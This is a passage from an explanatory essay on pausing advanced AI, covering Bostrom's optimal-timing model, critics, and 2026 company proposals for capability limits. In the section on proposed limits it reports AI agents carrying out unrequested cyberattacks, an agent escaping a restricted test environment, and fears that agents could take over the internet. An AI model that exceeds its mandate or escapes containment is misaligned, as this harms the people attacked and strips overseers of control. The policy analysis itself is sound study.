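Restraint may also hand the lead to less careful people. If a company is four months ahead and pauses for six, it will end up two months behind a rival that continues at the same pace. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, as long as it lasts no longer than the company's lead. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, so the pause would be short.

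Governments would have to enforce longer pauses, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* warns that this takes enormous resources. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was possible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Advanced AI also has a bottleneck, since it needs large numbers of specialised chips, but a finished model can be copied in minutes.

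Some of the other drawbacks in Bostrom's list of fourteen are political. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. A temporary pause might also become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

### The best time to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper mostly weighs the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, but the patient might die first.

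He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch of superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of failure, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

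Most people who favour restraint want to delay the launch of superintelligence, not prevent it, so the next model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is more relevant. In it, safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year, while people continue to die of other causes. This table gives some of the waiting times the paper finds optimal.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
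|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

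The formula behind the table is t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here t is the best wait in years, p is the risk at the start, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the part in square brackets is less than 1, launching immediately is best. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points, which is how much higher the yearly death rate is before a successful launch than after it.

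Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the risk at the best time to launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the risk at the start. If safety research halves the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 3.4%, whether it began at 20% or 80%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best time is when it has fallen to nearly 19%.

AI could change these results by speeding up safety research. Each year of waiting would then achieve more, as it does for defences that need only research. Suppose the risk would have fallen by 10% a year, but AI does four years of that work in one, so the risk falls by 34% a year. By Bostrom's formula, the best wait shrinks from 9.4 years to 5.3 if the risk starts at 50%, but grows from eight months to about three years if it starts at 20%. In both cases the risk at launch falls from nearly 19% to about 5%.

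Bostrom tests several other assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, they should generally wait longer, since they value the extra centuries less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should wait less. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones.

He also considers a model in which safety research speeds up once a system that is ready to launch exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work instead of guessing from weaker versions. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach this point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on his guess about when safety research will be most productive, and on the leading developer being able to pause just when its rivals have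 most reason to catch up.

The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Someone who also cares about future generations will accept ordinary deaths during a delay to reduce the risk of extinction. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk from launching AI with the risk of extinction from other causes during the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that this background risk is 0.1% a year and safety research halves the AI risk every year. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.14%, far below Bostrom's 3.4%. Starting from 20%, this takes about seven years instead of 2.6, so the best delay depends heavily on whose lives the model includes.

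Critics objected to the paper's emphasis more than to its mathematics. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström called its support for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a reason to hurry and forget the assumptions. Bostrom writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

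The model also doesn't apply to every hazardous discovery. People in the model hurry because success brings more than a thousand years of extra life. A method for making a deadlier virus brings nothing comparable, so there is no reason to want it sooner.

### A proposed limit on AI capability

The leading AI companies began to publicly discuss buying time in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models. He was worried by the recent acceleration and by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

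Amodei thinks the pause that some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late. The argument is less convincing for preparations that don't require a powerful model. For example, governments could have spent the years since 2023 learning how to inspect data centres and negotiating inspections with each other.

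Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to agreements among democratic countries and finally worldwide. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called for laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

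The hazard here is a model that people can't monitor, and the defence is a better way of monitoring it. If companies kept to the limit, they would not build such a model until they had a way to monitor it, so there would be no exposure. The proposal also ties the end of the wait to a result instead of a date. Bostrom similarly concludes, after adding safety tests to his model, that it is better to launch sooner if tests go well and later if they go badly than to fix a date in advance.

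But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and they say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

The limits would also need a measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they would help competitors gauge its progress. Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips, and a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this makes it a much better basis for limits than computing power alone.

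Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored about the same on text prediction but 127 and 149 for general capability. A limit on perplexity that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o3 as well.

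Such a limit could make things worse. According to Lorica, Kaplan replied that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that they could spend the wait looking for better ways to train models. That would create an overhang of training methods instead of chips. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree on several measures and probably let outsiders see what their researchers were working on.

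Others doubt that companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A company in the lead might welcome a limit that preserved its position, which is a good reason to want independent enforcement. But a limit can reduce a danger even if the company that proposes it also benefits.

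### What people would have to do with the time

The value of a pause depends mostly on what people do during it. They should start with the parts of a defence that AI can't speed up. In the example with 18 months of deployment, a six-month delay gains the full six months if factories and regulators are already at work, but nothing if they wait until the hazard appears. Preparing for a possible pandemic means making masks and installing lamps. Preparing for a cyberattack may mean replacing equipment that no longer receives updates, since AI can write a software fix but can't replace the machines in every hospital.

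Research on the defence also has to continue, with the best AI available, so a pause should be as narrow as the danger allows. Stopping work on one kind of virus leaves vaccine research almost untouched, whereas stopping all AI research could stop work on making AI safe. If the danger is the AI model itself, a narrow pause might mean that developers don't release it or make it more powerful, while safety researchers continue to test it.

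The organisers of the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses used them largely to assess risks and write rules. That was probably enough when accidents were the main concern. It would not be enough for a discovery that somebody might deliberately misuse, because that person could ignore the rules. A pause on such a discovery needs to end with a working defence, such as a monitoring method that detects misbehaviour in test models, or protective equipment that has reached the people who need it. Somebody other than the organisers should check that the defence works.

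Suppose, as a made-up example, that each month of exposure carries a 0.5% chance that somebody releases a new virus that kills 50 million people. Shortening exposure by six months then saves 1.5 million lives on average. If the same pause delays medical research that would have saved 100,000 lives a month, it leads to 600,000 deaths. The pause still saves far more lives than it loses, and it does even better if medical research can continue. But if work on masks and lamps also stops for six months, exposure is no shorter, so the pause only postpones the danger and the 600,000 people still die.
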